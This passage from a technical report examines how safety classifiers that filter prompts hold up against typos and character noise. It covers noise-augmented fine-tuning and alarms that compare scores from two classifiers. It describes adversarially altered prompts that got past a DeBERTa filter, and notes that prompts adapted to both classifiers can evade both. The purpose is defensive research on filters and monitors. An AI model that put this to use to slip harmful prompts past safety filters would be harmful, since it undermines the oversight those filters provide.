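In the comparison of two BERT models described earlier, adding noisy copies to the training data raised the share of the score retained at 10% character noise from 52% to 59%, which cut the loss by about one seventh. Tao and colleagues report slightly lower performance on clean text. Training on character noise improved only the response to character noise, but a mixture of character errors, keyboard errors and missing words was just as effective and also preserved robustness to missing words.

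The same approach also improved generative models, with larger gains in some cases. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on noisy text raised its accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative by 5% when a tenth of the characters were wrong, 6% when a fifth were wrong and 19% when three tenths were wrong, without lowering its accuracy on clean reviews. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy at classifying news by topic rose by 13% when three tenths of the characters were wrong. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, equal to about 0.5% of the model's parameters.

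The 19% improvement is for text much noisier than normal typing. The gain at 10% noise is more relevant, though most users produce far less noise than that. For a user who mistypes one word in 20, the improvement would probably be smaller, partly because the model already makes fewer errors on such text.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues trained only the upper layers of several existing generative models on noisy text. They measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed between clean and noisy text, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. With 10% character noise, the average difference fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Detokenization happens mainly in the lower layers, so the models may have learned to compensate for badly rebuilt words rather than to rebuild them better.

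The models differed more from one another after this training than before, so developers can't assume that a gain in one model will carry over to another. In adversarial training experiments by Howe and colleagues, no model reliably kept its gains when the alterations differed greatly from those in training.

The developer should add typos to harmless training prompts as well as harmful ones. If only the harmful prompts contained typos, the filter could learn to treat typos as a sign of an attack and flag harmless prompts that contain them. The set used to choose the threshold should also include harmless prompts with typos.

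### Watching for disagreement between two classifiers

An operator who can't change a filter can run a second classifier on the same prompt and compare the scores. If the two classifiers have different weaknesses, a large gap between the scores may mean that one of them has misclassified the prompt. The operator can then send the prompt to a stronger checker.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares the scores of a DeBERTa-based filter with those of a second classifier. The alarm went off when the two scores for a prompt differed by more than they did for 95% of clean prompts. The test used 49 prompts deliberately altered until the filter scored them as safe. With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, the alarm caught 37 of the 49, or 75.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 62% to 85%.

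A small encoder called Text-Moderation did better as the second classifier and caught 46 of the 49. Using both caught 48, and adding a third classifier caught no more. But every added classifier also brings false alarms. If the false alarms are independent and the classifiers have rates of $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$, the combined rate is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\phi_i)$$

If each comparison gives a false alarm for 5% of clean prompts, two comparisons would give one for 9.75%. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds to keep the overall rate at 5%, so some of the increase from 46 to 48 may come from raising more alarms.

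Because false alarms are this frequent, disagreement between the classifiers is better suited to deciding which prompts to escalate than to blocking them. But the second classifier still has to run on every prompt, so using a large guard model for it would cancel most of the savings from using a small filter.

Disagreement between the classifiers is useful only when one is right and the other wrong. When both already judged the text harmful, the alarm detected 1 case in 50, but these misses matter little because the filter blocks those prompts anyway. It is more serious when both classifiers miss a harmful prompt, because their scores agree and the alarm does not go off. Leong also found that a person who adapts prompts to both classifiers can sometimes get past both.

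The results are weak evidence about ordinary typing errors, because the 49 prompts had been altered to mislead the first filter. Typos aren't aimed at one classifier and may mislead both. For instance, the tokenizers of mBERT and Llama-3.2 have different vocabularies, but both break up *doctro*. If two filters each missed 20% of misspelled harmful prompts, together they would miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they always missed the same prompts.

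Leong also tested an alarm that compares one filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample, which could alert an operator to a new kind of traffic. The alarm went off correctly in 86.8% of tests, but most of the new prompts in those tests were harmful, so it may be less sensitive to a gradual increase in typos. With a more varied mix of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, but recalibrating the alarm on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

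Leong hypothesizes that prompts that misled DeBERTa often failed to mislead Llama Guard because the two classifiers use different tokenizers, but didn't test this. When Leong converted random sequences of 20 DeBERTa tokens to text, Llama Guard's tokenizer split them into about 35 tokens on average. Because the two classifiers place token boundaries differently, the same change to a prompt may affect them differently.

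Other results in the same work suggest that classifiers don't need different tokenizers to disagree in useful ways. Text-Moderation belongs to the same model family as the DeBERTa filter, yet its scores differed from the filter's more than Llama Guard's did. Pairing classifiers from different families had no clear advantage, although four classifiers are too few to rule one out. A proper test would need pairs of filters that differ only in their tokenizer, like the models in TokSuite.
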